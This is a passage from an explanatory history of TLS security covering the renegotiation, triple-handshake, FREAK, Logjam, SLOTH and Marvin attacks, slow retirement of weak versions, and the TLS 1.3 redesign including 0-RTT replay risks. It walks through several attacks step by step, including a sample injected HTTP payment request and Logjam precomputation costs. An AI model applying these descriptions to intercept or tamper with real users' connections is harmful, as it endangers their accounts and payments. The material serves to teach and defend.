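In 2023, 25 years after Bleichenbacher's original attack, a researcher at the software company Red Hat reported that the attack still worked through timing differences, according to iTnews' *"Marvin" breathes new life into Bleichenbacher's timing oracle attack*. To prevent this, a server has to take the same time to handle a good and a bad premaster secret, but that is as hard to program as the defence against Lucky 13, and programmers were still getting it wrong.

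### The renegotiation attack

In 2009, Marsh Ray and Steve Dispensa, of the authentication company PhoneFactor, described how an attacker could insert text at the start of someone else's connection without needing to decrypt anything. The attack uses renegotiation, a second full handshake inside an open connection.

Suppose the bank's customer logs in with a password and then asks for her balance. A web request starts with a line that names the action, followed by header lines, one of which contains her cookie. The attack works like this:

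1. The customer's browser sends a ClientHello to the bank. The attacker in the café intercepts it and holds it back.
2. The attacker opens their own TLS connection to the bank and sends the first part of a payment request, ending in the middle of a header line.
3. The attacker starts a renegotiation and passes on the customer's ClientHello as its first message. The customer's browser and the bank complete this handshake with each other, while the attacker relays the messages.
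4. The browser sends the customer's request, which the attacker can no longer read. The bank's software joins it to the text that arrived before the renegotiation.

The bank then receives this:

```
GET /pay?to=attacker&amount=500 HTTP/1.1
X-Ignore: GET /balance HTTP/1.1
Cookie: session=7f3a
```

The attacker sends the first line and "X-Ignore:", and the customer sends the rest. Web servers ignore headers they don't recognise, so the server discards the customer's own request and uses her cookie to authorise the attacker's payment.

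The browser and the bank both followed the standard, but the browser treated the handshake as the first of a new connection, while the bank treated it as the second of an existing one. The Finished messages didn't reveal the difference because they covered only the current handshake's messages.

The flaw seemed less serious at first because the attacker couldn't read the cookie or the bank's reply. But soon after the announcement, a student named Anil Kurmus used it to steal login details from Twitter. He inserted the beginning of a tweet, so Twitter published the victim's request, including the login details, as the rest of it.

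Many operators switched off renegotiation as a temporary defence. In February 2010, the IETF published a mandatory extension that adds a field to the hello messages. The field is empty in a first handshake, but when renegotiating, each side has to include the check values from the previous handshake's Finished messages. In the attack above, the customer's ClientHello has an empty field where the bank requires the value from its handshake with the attacker, so the bank closes the connection.

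The extension was useful only once servers supported it. A patched browser could not detect an attack on a bank's unpatched server, because the browser's side of the exchange was an ordinary first handshake. The browser could refuse to connect to any server without the extension, but that would have cut its users off from much of the web.

### The triple handshake attack

The extension relied on different handshakes always having different Finished values. In 2014, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues, who were developing a formally verified implementation of TLS, showed how to make two different connections produce the same values.

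The attack targets people who log in with a client certificate, as employees of some companies do. An employee visits a website the attacker controls and agrees to use her certificate there. The attacker wants to impersonate her on the company's server.

1. While the employee's browser connects to the attacker's website, the attacker connects to the company's server and copies the random values from each connection to the other. The browser encrypts a premaster secret with the attacker's public key. The attacker decrypts it and encrypts it again with the company's public key.
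2. The attacker makes both connections resume through the short form of the handshake. This form doesn't include certificates, so the messages are the same on both connections, and so are the Finished values.
3. The company's server asks to renegotiate and requests a client certificate. The attacker relays the messages between the browser and the server. The values from the previous handshake match, so the extension detects nothing, and the browser signs the handshake with the employee's key.

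The company's server now treats whatever the attacker sent earlier on the connection as if the employee had sent it. As in 2009, the attacker can't read anything sent after the last handshake.

The first step worked because the master secret did not depend on the server's certificate, so connections to two different servers could have the same one. The Finished values from the first handshake still differed between the connections because the transcript included the certificates. The attacker needed the resumption to remove that difference.

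Browser makers could block the attack by refusing to accept a different server certificate during renegotiation. In 2015, the IETF published another extension to remove the cause. It replaced the random values in the formula from the first section with a hash of the handshake messages, which include the certificate:

master secret = PRF(premaster secret, "extended master secret", hash of the handshake)

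Connections to different servers now have different master secrets, even if the attacker copies everything else. This works only if both the browser and the server support the extension.

### Export-grade cryptography and FREAK

In the 1990s, the US government restricted the export of strong cryptography. SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 therefore included deliberately weak "export" cipher suites, which limited RSA keys and Diffie-Hellman primes to 512 bits, so that American companies could sell their software abroad. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but many server operators left the export suites on, often because that was the default. This seemed harmless, since modern browsers didn't offer them.

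In 2015, a research group that included Bhargavan announced FREAK (Factoring RSA Export Keys). The attacker changes the browser's request for ordinary RSA key exchange into a request for export RSA. The server replies with a temporary 512-bit RSA key, signed with its long-term key. A browser that had asked for ordinary RSA should have rejected this message, but bugs in several TLS libraries made browsers accept and use the key.

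The attacker could then factor the 512-bit key to recover its private half, which took several hours on ordinary hardware at the time. Many servers kept the same temporary key until they restarted, so the attacker could factor it once and reuse the result against later connections. Updating the browsers fixed the bug, and operators could also protect their users by switching off the export suites.

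### Logjam

A few months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) presented Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Unlike FREAK, it didn't rely on a browser bug.

Suppose the bank's server normally uses a 1024-bit prime for Diffie-Hellman but still accepts the export version. The browser's ClientHello offers ordinary Diffie-Hellman, and the attacker changes the offer to export Diffie-Hellman. The server then signs and sends its Diffie-Hellman values as usual, but with a 512-bit prime p.

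The signature doesn't cover the name of the cipher suite, so the attacker can change the server's hello message to name ordinary Diffie-Hellman again and forward the signed values untouched. The browser verifies the signature and uses the short prime, because the message carrying it looks the same as an ordinary Diffie-Hellman message. At the time, most popular browsers accepted primes as short as 512 bits, and Safari accepted 16-bit primes. Wagner and Schneier had warned of a related flaw in SSL 3.0 in 1996.

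The browser and the server now have different records of the handshake, so the Finished check should expose the attack. To forge the server's Finished message before the browser times out, the attacker has to work out the server's secret number x from g^x mod p, which is called computing a discrete logarithm.

The fastest known method for primes like these is the number field sieve. Most of its work depends only on p and produces a database of the logarithms of many small numbers. To find a particular x, the attacker then only has to relate g^x mod p to numbers already in the database. Building the database takes a lot of computation, but the attacker can reuse it against every connection that uses the same prime.

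Adrian and colleagues needed seven days of computing for each 512-bit prime, using 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores for part of the work. They could then break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds (range 34 to 206).

Preparation for one prime worked against many servers, because 92.3% of the popular sites that supported export Diffie-Hellman used one of two primes. One was built into many versions of the Apache web server, and the other was the default in an Apache add-on called mod_ssl. Of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites, 8.4% accepted export Diffie-Hellman, so two weeks of preparation was enough to attack more than 7%.

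Seventy seconds is a long time for a browser to wait, but attackers could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely by sending it harmless TLS warnings, which reset its timer. The other browsers that Adrian and colleagues tested timed out after a minute. Automated programs such as git often had long time limits or none.

To save time, some browsers also sent their first request before receiving the server's Finished message. The attacker could record that request, which often contained a password or a cookie, and decrypt it later.

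In some cases, an attacker could decrypt a connection without altering the handshake, because the server already used a weak prime. Adrian and colleagues found 118 popular sites that used primes of 512 bits or fewer for ordinary Diffie-Hellman. They decrypted their own test connections to the FBI's website, which used OpenSSL's default 512-bit prime until April 2015.

### What a government could do against 1024-bit primes

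Most servers used 1024-bit primes for ordinary Diffie-Hellman, and many shared the same few primes. Adrian and colleagues estimated that the preparation for one such prime would take about 45 million core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). Breaking each connection that used that prime would then take about 30 core-days, which an attacker could divide among many processors.

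With specially designed chips, they thought the preparation might take a year and cost hundreds of millions of dollars per prime. The US cryptologic programme, which includes the National Security Agency (NSA), had a budget of $10.5 billion in 2012. The table shows how many of the popular HTTPS sites would have been exposed:

| Primes the attacker has prepared for | By listening only | By also altering the handshake |
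|---|---|---|
| All 512-bit primes | less than 0.1% | 8.4% |
| One 1024-bit prime | 17.9% | 37.1% |
| Ten 1024-bit primes | 24.0% | 56.1% |

An attacker who only listens leaves no trace and can also decrypt traffic recorded years earlier. Forward secrecy does not prevent this, because the attacker can calculate the discarded secret numbers from the recording. Security experts had been urging operators to switch from RSA key exchange to Diffie-Hellman for its forward secrecy. Adrian and colleagues concluded that this advice may have made many servers less secure.

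They also asked whether the NSA had already done this. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe a system that collects both sides of a key exchange from virtual private networks (VPNs, encrypted links that many companies use), sends them to powerful computers and gets back the keys. About two-thirds of the VPN servers in their scans preferred the same 1024-bit prime, so preparing for that one prime would have been very valuable. The documents fit this explanation but don't describe the method, and Adrian and colleagues acknowledged that the NSA could have used another.

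Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) lowered this rough cost estimate in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, an updated version of the paper. They put the preparation at about 6 million core-years and the special hardware at roughly $13 million, but warned that such estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten. Even so, many governments could afford the attack.

### SLOTH

The last attack in this group exploited MD5, an old hash function. When a client logs in with a certificate, it signs a hash of the handshake messages. TLS 1.0 and 1.1 used MD5 and SHA-1 together for RSA signatures. TLS 1.2 let the two sides choose a hash function so that they could move to stronger ones, but it also permitted MD5 on its own. Connections that used MD5 alone were weaker under TLS 1.2 than under the versions it replaced.

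Since 2004, researchers had been able to produce MD5 collisions, pairs of different inputs with the same hash. Many practitioners thought this didn't matter for the handshake because they believed an attacker would have to match the hash of a message someone else had already fixed, which is much harder than finding any two inputs that collide.

In 2016, Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent showed that they were mistaken. In their attack, SLOTH (Security Losses from Obsolete and Truncated Transcript Hashes), a client connects to the attacker's server while the attacker connects to the real one. The attacker chooses parts of its messages in both handshakes so that the two transcripts have the same MD5 hash. The client signs the hash of its handshake with the attacker, and the attacker presents that signature to the real server, which accepts it.

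The attack was practical for impersonating clients that log in with certificates, but impersonating a server still required far too much computation. The flaw was in the standard, which allowed MD5, and some libraries also had a bug that made them accept MD5 signatures even when they had not offered to. The fix was to remove support for MD5 signatures.

### Repairing the standard, the software and the settings

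The attacks on the handshake required different people to act, depending on where the flaws were:

| Attack | Standard | Software | Server settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renegotiation | Successive handshakes were not linked | | |
| Triple handshake | The master secret did not depend on the certificate | Browsers accepted a changed certificate | |
| FREAK | | Browsers accepted a key they had not asked for | Export suites left on |
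| Logjam | The signature did not cover the cipher suite | Browsers accepted very short primes | Export suites left on |
| SLOTH | MD5 signatures allowed | Some libraries accepted MD5 without offering it | |
| DROWN | SSL 2.0 replied too early | OpenSSL bugs | SSL 2.0 left on, keys shared between servers |
| ROBOT and Marvin | Old RSA encoding kept | Countermeasure missing or incomplete | |

Browser makers and server operators could sometimes contain a flaw in the protocol without changing the standard. The flaw behind Logjam would have disappeared if servers had signed the name of the cipher suite, but a browser that required this could not have used Diffie-Hellman with any existing server. Browser makers chose to reject short primes instead. Internet Explorer, Firefox and Chrome began moving to a minimum of 1024 bits, and the hosting company Akamai removed export suites from its servers.

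This stopped the attack on 512-bit primes, but browsers still accepted the shared 1024-bit primes that a government might be able to break. Adrian and colleagues recommended primes of at least 2048 bits in the short term. In the long term, they wanted operators to switch to elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman, which uses arithmetic on points of a curve instead of arithmetic with large primes. Attackers gain much less from preparing in advance against this version. By 2019, Chrome had dropped the older form of Diffie-Hellman.

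## Why did known weaknesses stay in use for years?

Cryptographers had described many of the weaknesses in the last two sections long before anyone exploited them. *Attacks on TLS* (Stebila, 2020) lists the known attacks by year and marks the seven that had an earlier theoretical basis. In those seven cases, the practical attack came between 5 and 16 years after the theory.

After a warning, the IETF had to change the standard, and then software makers and server operators had to follow. The table shows how long this took for six weaknesses:

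| Weakness | First warning | Practical attack | Removed from the standard | Decline in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable CBC starting values | 1995 | 2011 (BEAST) | 2006, in TLS 1.1 | About 90% of popular sites still supported TLS 1.0 in February 2018 |
| Compression | 2002 | 2012 (CRIME) | 2018, in TLS 1.3 | Browser makers and operators switched it off after CRIME |
| Signature that omits the cipher suite | 1996 | 2015 (Logjam) | Export suites in 2006, the signature flaw in 2018 | 8.4% of popular HTTPS sites still accepted export Diffie-Hellman in 2015 |
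| RC4 | 2000 | 2013 | 2015 | 74.5% of popular sites still allowed it in February 2015, then use fell quickly |
| Old RSA encoding | 1998 | 1998 | 2018 in TLS 1.3, 2026 in TLS 1.2 | Almost a third of the 100 most popular sites were vulnerable in 2017 |
| SSL 2.0 | By 1996 | 2016 (DROWN) | 2011 | 3.5% of popular sites still supported it in February 2018 |

Some of these dates are debatable. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway gave the 1995 warning about CBC mode while commenting on proposals for a different protocol. Stebila counts from 2002, when Bodo Möller described the problem in TLS. Stebila treats Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper on the RSA encoding as the theory and dates the practical attacks to 2014.

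The table also leaves out any warnings that never led to an attack, so it can't show how often a theoretical weakness leads to a real one. Some attacks came without a warning. Stebila lists no earlier theory for the renegotiation and triple handshake attacks.

### Wagner and Schneier's warning

One of the longest delays in the table began in 1996, when David Wagner and Bruce Schneier analysed SSL 3.0, which Netscape released that year. They pointed out that the server's signature didn't cover the name of the cipher suite, so an attacker could trick a browser into using the signed values with a suite the server hadn't chosen.

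The IETF kept this kind of signature in TLS 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. In 2012, other researchers published a new attack based on the same flaw, and Logjam followed in 2015. Van der Merwe writes that the developers of TLS seem to have forgotten or ignored the 1996 warning. She suggests they may have been relaxed about it because neither the 1996 paper nor the later work contained a practical attack.

She also argues that the standards process wasn't to blame for Logjam, since the IETF had dropped the export cipher suites from TLS 1.1 in 2006. This seems too generous. Dropping those suites removed the 512-bit primes only from servers that no longer supported TLS 1.0, and most servers still did. The signature flaw, which Wagner and Schneier had warned about, remained in the standard for another 12 years.

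### Waiting for a working attack

Other warnings had little effect until someone demonstrated an attack. In 2002, John Kelsey described how compression can leak information about encrypted text. TLS 1.1 and 1.2 still allowed compression, and some browsers and many servers supported it in 2012, when Duong and Rizzo used it to steal cookies.

Even a real attack could be too impractical to persuade operators. According to SSL Labs' *SSL Pulse*, a survey of about 150,000 popular websites, experts knew of weaknesses in RC4 before 2013 but thought they didn't affect SSL. The 2013 attack showed that they did, but it was slow and generated many terabytes of traffic. Van der Merwe considers this a major reason RC4 remained popular. In February 2015, 74.5% of the sites in the SSL Pulse survey still allowed it.

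Van der Merwe and her colleagues developed their more efficient attack on passwords partly to make RC4 "indefensible", so that operators would have to abandon it. The IETF banned the cipher the same year.

In van der Merwe's view, the people who developed and ran TLS seemed to need a working attack before they would replace a weak design instead of patching it. Waiting for one leaves users exposed, because a replacement takes years to reach most servers.

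Removing an algorithm can break software that depends on it, which is a reason to wait. Van der Merwe calls it naive to expect the IETF to remove every algorithm as soon as someone finds a weakness. But she thinks the IETF could have started phasing out RC4 much sooner, because TLS 1.2 had offered AES-GCM as an alternative since 2008. She also criticises the working group for allowing TLS 1.2 signatures that used MD5 alone.

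### Compatibility and confidence in patches

A TLS connection works only if both sides have an option in common. If a browser maker removes an old option, its users can't reach servers that support nothing newer. If a server operator removes it, people with old browsers can't reach the website. Each side therefore has a reason to wait for the other, and while both keep the old option, attackers can use it too.

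Patches made it easier to justify putting off replacing weak designs. The designers of TLS kept the old RSA encoding, and van der Merwe presumes that compatibility and their trust in the patch together outweighed OAEP's better security.

Trust in the countermeasure to Bleichenbacher's attack was misplaced, because many programmers implemented it incorrectly. *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2*, the IETF document that banned RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2, reports that new variants of the attack appear every few years because the countermeasure is so difficult to implement correctly.

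The same thing happened with padding in CBC mode, where Lucky 13 defeated the patch. Van der Merwe concludes that, with hindsight, replacing the construction early would have taken less effort and done less damage to the protocol's reputation.

### Slow upgrades

The IETF fixed the predictable starting values five years before BEAST, but people were slow to adopt the new version. Van der Merwe names three obstacles: many different systems use TLS, major software makers were reluctant to implement new versions (especially TLS 1.2), and users, particularly those who run servers, were slow to upgrade. The designers of TLS 1.3 later found that some network equipment also interfered with new versions.

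Operators who upgraded often left the old versions on. In February 2018, about 90% of the sites in the SSL Pulse survey supported TLS 1.2, and about 90% still supported TLS 1.0, which was then 19 years old. Supporting both let old browsers connect, but it also gave attackers an older version to downgrade connections to.

Outdated advice, like outdated software, could keep a weakness in use for years. The advice in 2011 was to use RC4 as a defense against the BEAST attack, though connections using TLS 1.1 or 1.2 didn't need it. Yet in January 2015, a survey of about 400,000 popular websites found that 8.75% forced browsers to use RC4 even with those versions. Another 3,712 sites supported no other cipher. Some of these sites' operators had probably followed the 2011 advice and never reviewed it.

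Operators have little incentive to switch off an old version. Some customers may no longer be able to connect, and they will complain. Most customers will never notice if the old version stays on, because their browsers choose something newer. In 2021, the security company F5 found that the 100 most popular sites were more likely to support SSL 3.0, TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1 than servers with much less traffic, according to TechRadar's *Many of the world's top websites still support older, deprecated security protocols*. The risk of cutting off customers could explain this, since very popular sites presumably have more visitors with old devices.

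Other operators don't maintain their servers well. Cyentia's study of web server configuration, *Weaving a Safer Web*, found that 67% of servers running older TLS versions also had significant problems with basic software patching. Organisations that hosted their own servers were more likely to have outdated TLS than those that used a leading cloud provider.

### What researchers gained from attacks

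Van der Merwe and her supervisor, Kenny Paterson, describe the development of TLS 1.2 and earlier versions as "design-release-break-patch". Van der Merwe argues that researchers gained most from producing and publicising high-impact attacks on versions already in use. Finding the same flaw in a draft would have protected users, but given the researcher a much less dramatic result to announce. By the time researchers had a strong reason to examine a version closely, millions of people depended on it.

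People responded very differently to warnings about the predictable starting values than to an attack that used them. Rogaway and Möller described the problem in unpublished manuscripts. Duong and Rizzo's BEAST attack used it to steal a cookie from a browser, and van der Merwe credits BEAST and CRIME with triggering the surge in research that followed. Academic careers can't be the whole explanation, because both attacks came from the hacker community and neither had a formal research paper.

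These incentives also had benefits, because without dramatic attacks operators might have kept RC4 and export cipher suites even longer. But users bore the risk from the time an attack was discovered until the repair spread.

Van der Merwe also defends the old system on the grounds that the tools for analysing a protocol as complicated as TLS before release did not yet exist. When the IETF published TLS 1.2 in 2008, an early mathematical analysis covered only key exchange without authentication. Another, from 2010, left out the encryption of the Finished messages. No analysis fully considered how different kinds of handshake interact until the triple handshake attack in 2014. She therefore finds it understandable, "natural even", that most analysis came after release.

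This defence works well for the renegotiation and triple handshake attacks, which depended on interactions that were hard to find by hand. It works less well for the weaknesses in the table. Researchers had already found those without the new tools, and in several cases a safer alternative was available. Better analysis would not have made operators switch off SSL 2.0 or RC4 sooner.

### How many servers still accept the old versions?

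The oldest versions have declined slowly but steadily. These surveys cover different groups of servers, so the figures are not directly comparable from one row to the next:

| Date | Servers surveyed | SSL 2.0 | SSL 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | About 150,000 popular sites | 3.5% | |
| 2021 | Public web servers | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| April 2023 | Popular sites | 0.2% | |
| June 2023 | Public web servers | 0.35% | |
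| December 2025 | Public web servers | About 145,000 servers | A little over 1 million servers |

The figures for popular sites come from SSL Pulse. The 2021 figures come from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors security threats. Jan Kopriva, who writes for the centre, has followed the decline since then using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The June 2023 figure comes from *After 28 years, SSLv2 is still not gone from the internet* (Kopriva, 2023).

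In February 2025, when SSL 2.0 was almost 30 years old, nearly 423,000 public internet addresses still accepted it, according to *SSL 2.0 turns 30 this Sunday* (Kopriva, 2025). The count included web servers, mail servers and other machines. More than half of the addresses were in the United States, Kazakhstan and Tunisia. The number of web servers accepting SSL 2.0 fell from over 320,000 in January to about 145,000 in December. The December figures come from *Positive trends related to public IP ranges from the year 2025* (Kopriva, 2025), which warns that Shodan's data shows general trends, not exact numbers.

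Kopriva thinks these servers' support for SSL 2.0 may not be much of a problem in itself, because modern browsers can't use it. He is more concerned that machines this outdated probably have other security holes. But DROWN showed that SSL 2.0 can endanger people who never use it, if the old machine shares an RSA key with a modern website.

Most surveys of this kind count the versions that a server is willing to accept. Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, appears to count the version that each site chose when his software connected to it, which is closer to what a modern browser would get:

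| Version | Sites in June 2022 | Sites in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | 378,162 | 576,464 |
| TLS 1.2 | 180,121 | 70,395 |
| TLS 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| TLS 1.0 | 512 | 106 |

On this measure, TLS 1.3 now accounts for about 89% of sites and TLS 1.2 for almost all the rest. The figure for TLS 1.1 is zero, but a site that chose TLS 1.3 in this survey might still accept TLS 1.1 from an older browser.

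Helme attributes much of the recent progress in web encryption to default settings at large providers rather than decisions by individual website owners. For example, Cloudflare and Google, which handle connections for a large share of popular sites, turned on a new key exchange method designed to resist quantum computers, and it soon became the most common one in his survey. A few companies can now update hundreds of thousands of websites at once, which nobody could do when most operators ran their own servers.

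Email has moved more slowly. At the end of 2024, about 30% of mail servers supported TLS 1.3, and Kopriva found that TLS 1.0 and 1.1 still had about the same level of support. Mail servers often send a message unencrypted if they can't agree on a TLS version, so an operator who disables an old version may leave some messages with no protection at all.

### Formal retirement

The IETF can deprecate an old version by publishing an instruction to stop using it, but it can't switch the version off. It deprecated SSL 2.0 in 2011, SSL 3.0 in 2015, and TLS 1.0 and 1.1 together in 2021. In each case, a newer version had been available for 13 to 16 years.

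Deprecation did not always have an immediate effect. In 2021, the SANS Internet Storm Center found that support for TLS 1.0 and 1.1 on web servers had barely changed in six months. It did not consider this a serious problem, because most browsers would no longer use those versions unless specifically configured to.

TLS 1.2 is not yet deprecated, but the IETF has begun to restrict it. In 2022, its recommendations still required support for TLS 1.2 and only encouraged support for TLS 1.3. *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) now requires new protocols to make TLS 1.3 the default and allows TLS 1.2 only as an additional option. The rule doesn't apply to DTLS, because DTLS 1.3 is not yet widely available.

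Salz and Aviram acknowledge that operators can still run TLS 1.2 securely, but say this is much harder than using TLS 1.3. An operator has to disable most of the original key exchange methods, avoid RC4, and either turn off renegotiation or install the extension that protects it. The IETF has no plans to add quantum-resistant encryption to TLS 1.2, so anyone who needs it will have to upgrade.

RSA key exchange was not banned in TLS 1.2 until July 2026, 28 years after Bleichenbacher's attack. The banned cipher suites include TLS_RSA_WITH_AES_128_CBC_SHA, which every standard TLS 1.2 implementation originally had to support.

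Aviram's document also bans the older form of Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.2, partly because of a side effect of the response to Logjam. After that attack, experts encouraged operators to generate their own primes instead of sharing a few common ones, and many did. But a browser has no practical way to check whether an unfamiliar prime is safe. If it accepted only primes from an approved list, it would have to reject all the servers that had followed the advice. TLS 1.2 also gives the browser no way to request a different prime during the handshake.

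Some testing services are already preparing for the end of TLS 1.2. How's My SSL?, which checks the security of browsers and other client software, announced in *TLS 1.3, 1.2, and post-quantum ranking changes* (2026) that it would rate TLS 1.2 connections "Improvable" from June 2026 and "Bad" from 14 December.

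## What did TLS 1.3 change, and how was it rolled out?

In August 2013, Eric Rescorla presented the IETF with a wish list for the next version of TLS. He wanted a faster handshake, more of it encrypted, better protection against attacks that cross from one protocol to another (as DROWN later did), and fewer old features. According to *A Detailed Look at RFC 8446 (a.k.a. TLS 1.3)* (Sullivan, 2018), these were still the main aims when the standard came out five years later. The designers met the security aims mostly by removing weak options, which earlier versions had kept and protected with countermeasures.

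### What the designers removed and added

| Change in TLS 1.3 | Attacks it rules out |
|---|---|
| No RSA key exchange | Bleichenbacher's attack, DROWN, ROBOT, Marvin, and decrypting old recordings with a stolen private key |
| No CBC mode, only authenticated encryption | Vaudenay's padding oracle, BEAST, Lucky 13, POODLE |
| No RC4 | Attacks on biases in the keystream |
| No compression | CRIME |
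| No renegotiation | The renegotiation attack of 2009 and the last step of the triple handshake attack |
| No MD5 or SHA-1 in handshake signatures | SLOTH |
| No export suites or home-made Diffie-Hellman primes | FREAK, Logjam |
| The server signs the whole handshake | FREAK, Logjam and other changes to the list of algorithms |
| Keys depend on the whole handshake | The triple handshake attack |
| A marker in the server's random value | Many downgrades to TLS 1.2 or older |

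The table applies only to connections that use TLS 1.3. If the bank's server also accepts RSA key exchange under TLS 1.2, an attacker may be able to use Bleichenbacher's method to forge the signature that a TLS 1.3 handshake needs. Rescorla notes that operators can prevent this by disabling RSA key exchange in every version. BREACH still works because websites compress their pages before TLS encrypts them.

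The new signature stops Logjam much earlier than the Finished check could. If the attacker changes the browser's request from strong to weak Diffie-Hellman, the server signs a transcript that contains the altered request. The browser checks the signature against the request it actually sent, finds that they don't match, and closes the connection. Breaking the weak key exchange no longer helps the attacker, who would also need the bank's private key to produce a valid signature.

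TLS 1.3 also builds in the 2015 repair for the triple handshake attack. The session keys and the secret for resuming a connection always depend on the transcript, so an attacker can't use resumption to erase the differences between two connections.

The downgrade marker protects browsers that support TLS 1.3 but still accept TLS 1.2. An attacker might delete TLS 1.3 from the browser's list of versions so that the server replies with TLS 1.2. A server that supports TLS 1.3 must end the random value in any TLS 1.2 reply with eight fixed bytes, which spell "DOWNGRD" followed by the number 1. A browser that offered TLS 1.3 recognises these bytes as evidence of tampering and closes the connection, while an older browser ignores them.

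The attacker can't erase the marker if the TLS 1.2 connection uses ephemeral Diffie-Hellman, because the server's signature covers both random values. With RSA key exchange, the server doesn't sign these values, so the marker gives no protection.

The designers also reduced the number of choices. In older versions, each cipher suite specified the key exchange, signature type, cipher and hash function together, so every new cipher needed an entry for each valid combination. Four kinds of key exchange, three of signature and five ciphers could require 60 entries. TLS 1.3 lists key exchanges, signatures and ciphers separately, so the same options would need 12 entries in total.

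Operators must now choose from a list of approved Diffie-Hellman primes and elliptic curves rather than generate their own primes, because some had used primes that were too short or lacked the necessary mathematical properties. Sullivan explains that the designers kept several options because TLS would be hard to update if it had only one and that one turned out to be insecure.

### A handshake in one round trip

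Fewer options also made the handshake faster. In TLS 1.2, the browser had to wait for the server to choose RSA or Diffie-Hellman and, for Diffie-Hellman, which prime to use. In TLS 1.3, almost every new connection uses some form of Diffie-Hellman from a short list, so the browser can guess what the server will accept.

When the customer opens her bank's website, the handshake now works like this:

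1. The browser sends a ClientHello with its supported versions and ciphers, a random value and a key share. The key share is the browser's half of a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which it used to send only after the server had replied. Chrome, for example, sends a key share for a popular elliptic curve called X25519.
2. The server replies with a ServerHello, which contains its choices, its own random value and its own key share. Both sides can now compute the shared secret, and they encrypt everything that follows.
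3. Without waiting for an answer, the server also sends its certificate, a signature over the handshake so far and a Finished message.
4. The browser checks all three. It then sends its own Finished message together with its first request, such as the one for the login page.

The browser sends its request after one round trip instead of two. If the server can't use the browser's first key share, it requests a different one, which adds a second round trip. This retry stays in the transcript, so an attacker can't secretly trigger one to switch the two sides to a different algorithm.

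An eavesdropper can no longer read the server's certificate, which TLS 1.2 sent unencrypted. They can usually still see the name of the website, because the browser includes it in the ClientHello. A newer extension called Encrypted Client Hello can hide the name as well.

### Sending data before the server replies

TLS 1.3 has an even faster mode for returning visitors, called 0-RTT (zero round-trip time). Speed had become more important because websites were starting to encrypt all their pages, while many had previously encrypted only logins and payments. Sullivan notes that delays on mobile networks can reach 200 milliseconds, which people notice. An extra round trip on every new connection could make encrypted websites feel slower than unencrypted ones.

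After an ordinary handshake, the server can give the browser a session ticket, which identifies a secret that both sides derived from that handshake. On the customer's next visit, her browser can use this secret, called a pre-shared key, to encrypt a request that it sends with the ClientHello. The server can then start work on the request immediately.

The drawback is that an attacker can replay the request. In an ordinary handshake, the server contributes a new random value to the keys, so a recording from one connection is useless in another. But the browser encrypts 0-RTT data before the server has contributed anything. The attacker in the café can copy the ClientHello and the encrypted request and resend them to the bank. If the server has no record of the first copy, it will derive the same key, decrypt the request and act on it again.

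The attacker doesn't need to read the request. If it was a payment order, the bank might pay twice. An attacker could also hold back an instruction to delete a file and replay it after the user has created a new one. By replaying a request many times, they could measure how long the server takes to process a secret value, much as in the timing attacks on CBC mode.

There is another way to duplicate a request, which works even if the server never accepts the same 0-RTT data twice:

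1. The attacker forwards the browser's 0-RTT request to one of the bank's data centres, which carries it out, but blocks the reply.
2. The attacker sends the same ClientHello to a second data centre, which has no record of the ticket. It rejects the 0-RTT data and continues with an ordinary handshake.
3. The browser assumes that the bank has not received its request and sends it again over the new connection.

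Rescorla writes that TLS cannot prevent this, because the second request is a genuine new message from the browser. The bank's own software has to recognise the duplicate.

0-RTT data may also lack forward secrecy. Many servers put each visitor's secret in the ticket instead of storing it, and encrypt the ticket with a key that only the server knows. Someone who records the traffic and later steals that key can decrypt the 0-RTT data.

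Servers can prevent simple replays by accepting each ticket only once, or by remembering recent ClientHellos and rejecting repeats. This works well on one machine, but a large website has many machines in several countries, and they would all have to consult the same record. Rescorla acknowledges that not every operator will do this, and requires only that each server accept a given 0-RTT handshake at most once. A site with 500 servers that don't share records could therefore still accept the same handshake 500 times.

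The designers accepted these weaknesses partly because web developers already faced a milder form of the problem. Browsers often repeat a request when a connection fails, so web applications already had to handle duplicates. The designers also made 0-RTT optional. A TLS library must leave it off unless an application explicitly enables it, and each application protocol needs rules about which messages are safe to send this way, because loading a page is normally safe but ordering a payment is not.

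This is less reliable than removing a weakness. Some websites, like the bank in the renegotiation example, carry out actions when a browser loads an address. Developers have to understand the risk and find every such case, and many misapplied the equally clear instructions for countering Bleichenbacher's attack. Unlike the older weaknesses, though, replay was covered by warnings in the standard from the start, and operators who don't need the extra speed can avoid the risk completely.

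### Companies that wanted to inspect their own traffic

Removing RSA key exchange also broke a monitoring method that large companies relied on. Banks encrypt traffic inside their own data centres, and many loaded copies of their servers' private keys onto monitoring equipment so that it could decrypt a copy of the traffic and look for malware, stolen data or the cause of a fault. With ephemeral Diffie-Hellman, the private key can't decrypt the traffic.

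In September 2016, Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of a US financial trade group, asked the TLS working group to keep RSA key exchange. Kenny Paterson, who had helped discover Lucky 13, answered no, writing that the working group was trying to build a more secure internet and had dropped RSA key exchange about a dozen drafts earlier.

The companies then looked for a way to monitor TLS 1.3. In 2017, the cryptographer Matthew Green and several co-authors proposed that servers inside a data centre reuse one Diffie-Hellman secret for many connections and give a copy to the monitoring equipment. This required no change to the messages that browsers and servers exchange. The working group did not adopt the proposal, but in 2018 the European standards body ETSI published a variant of TLS 1.3 that worked similarly.

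The companies had a reasonable case, since they wanted to use their own keys to read traffic on their own networks for security. But forward secrecy is meant to eliminate stored secrets that can decrypt past connections, and a thief or a government could use such a secret as easily as the company could. A customer would also have no reliable way to tell whether her bank was using one on its public website.

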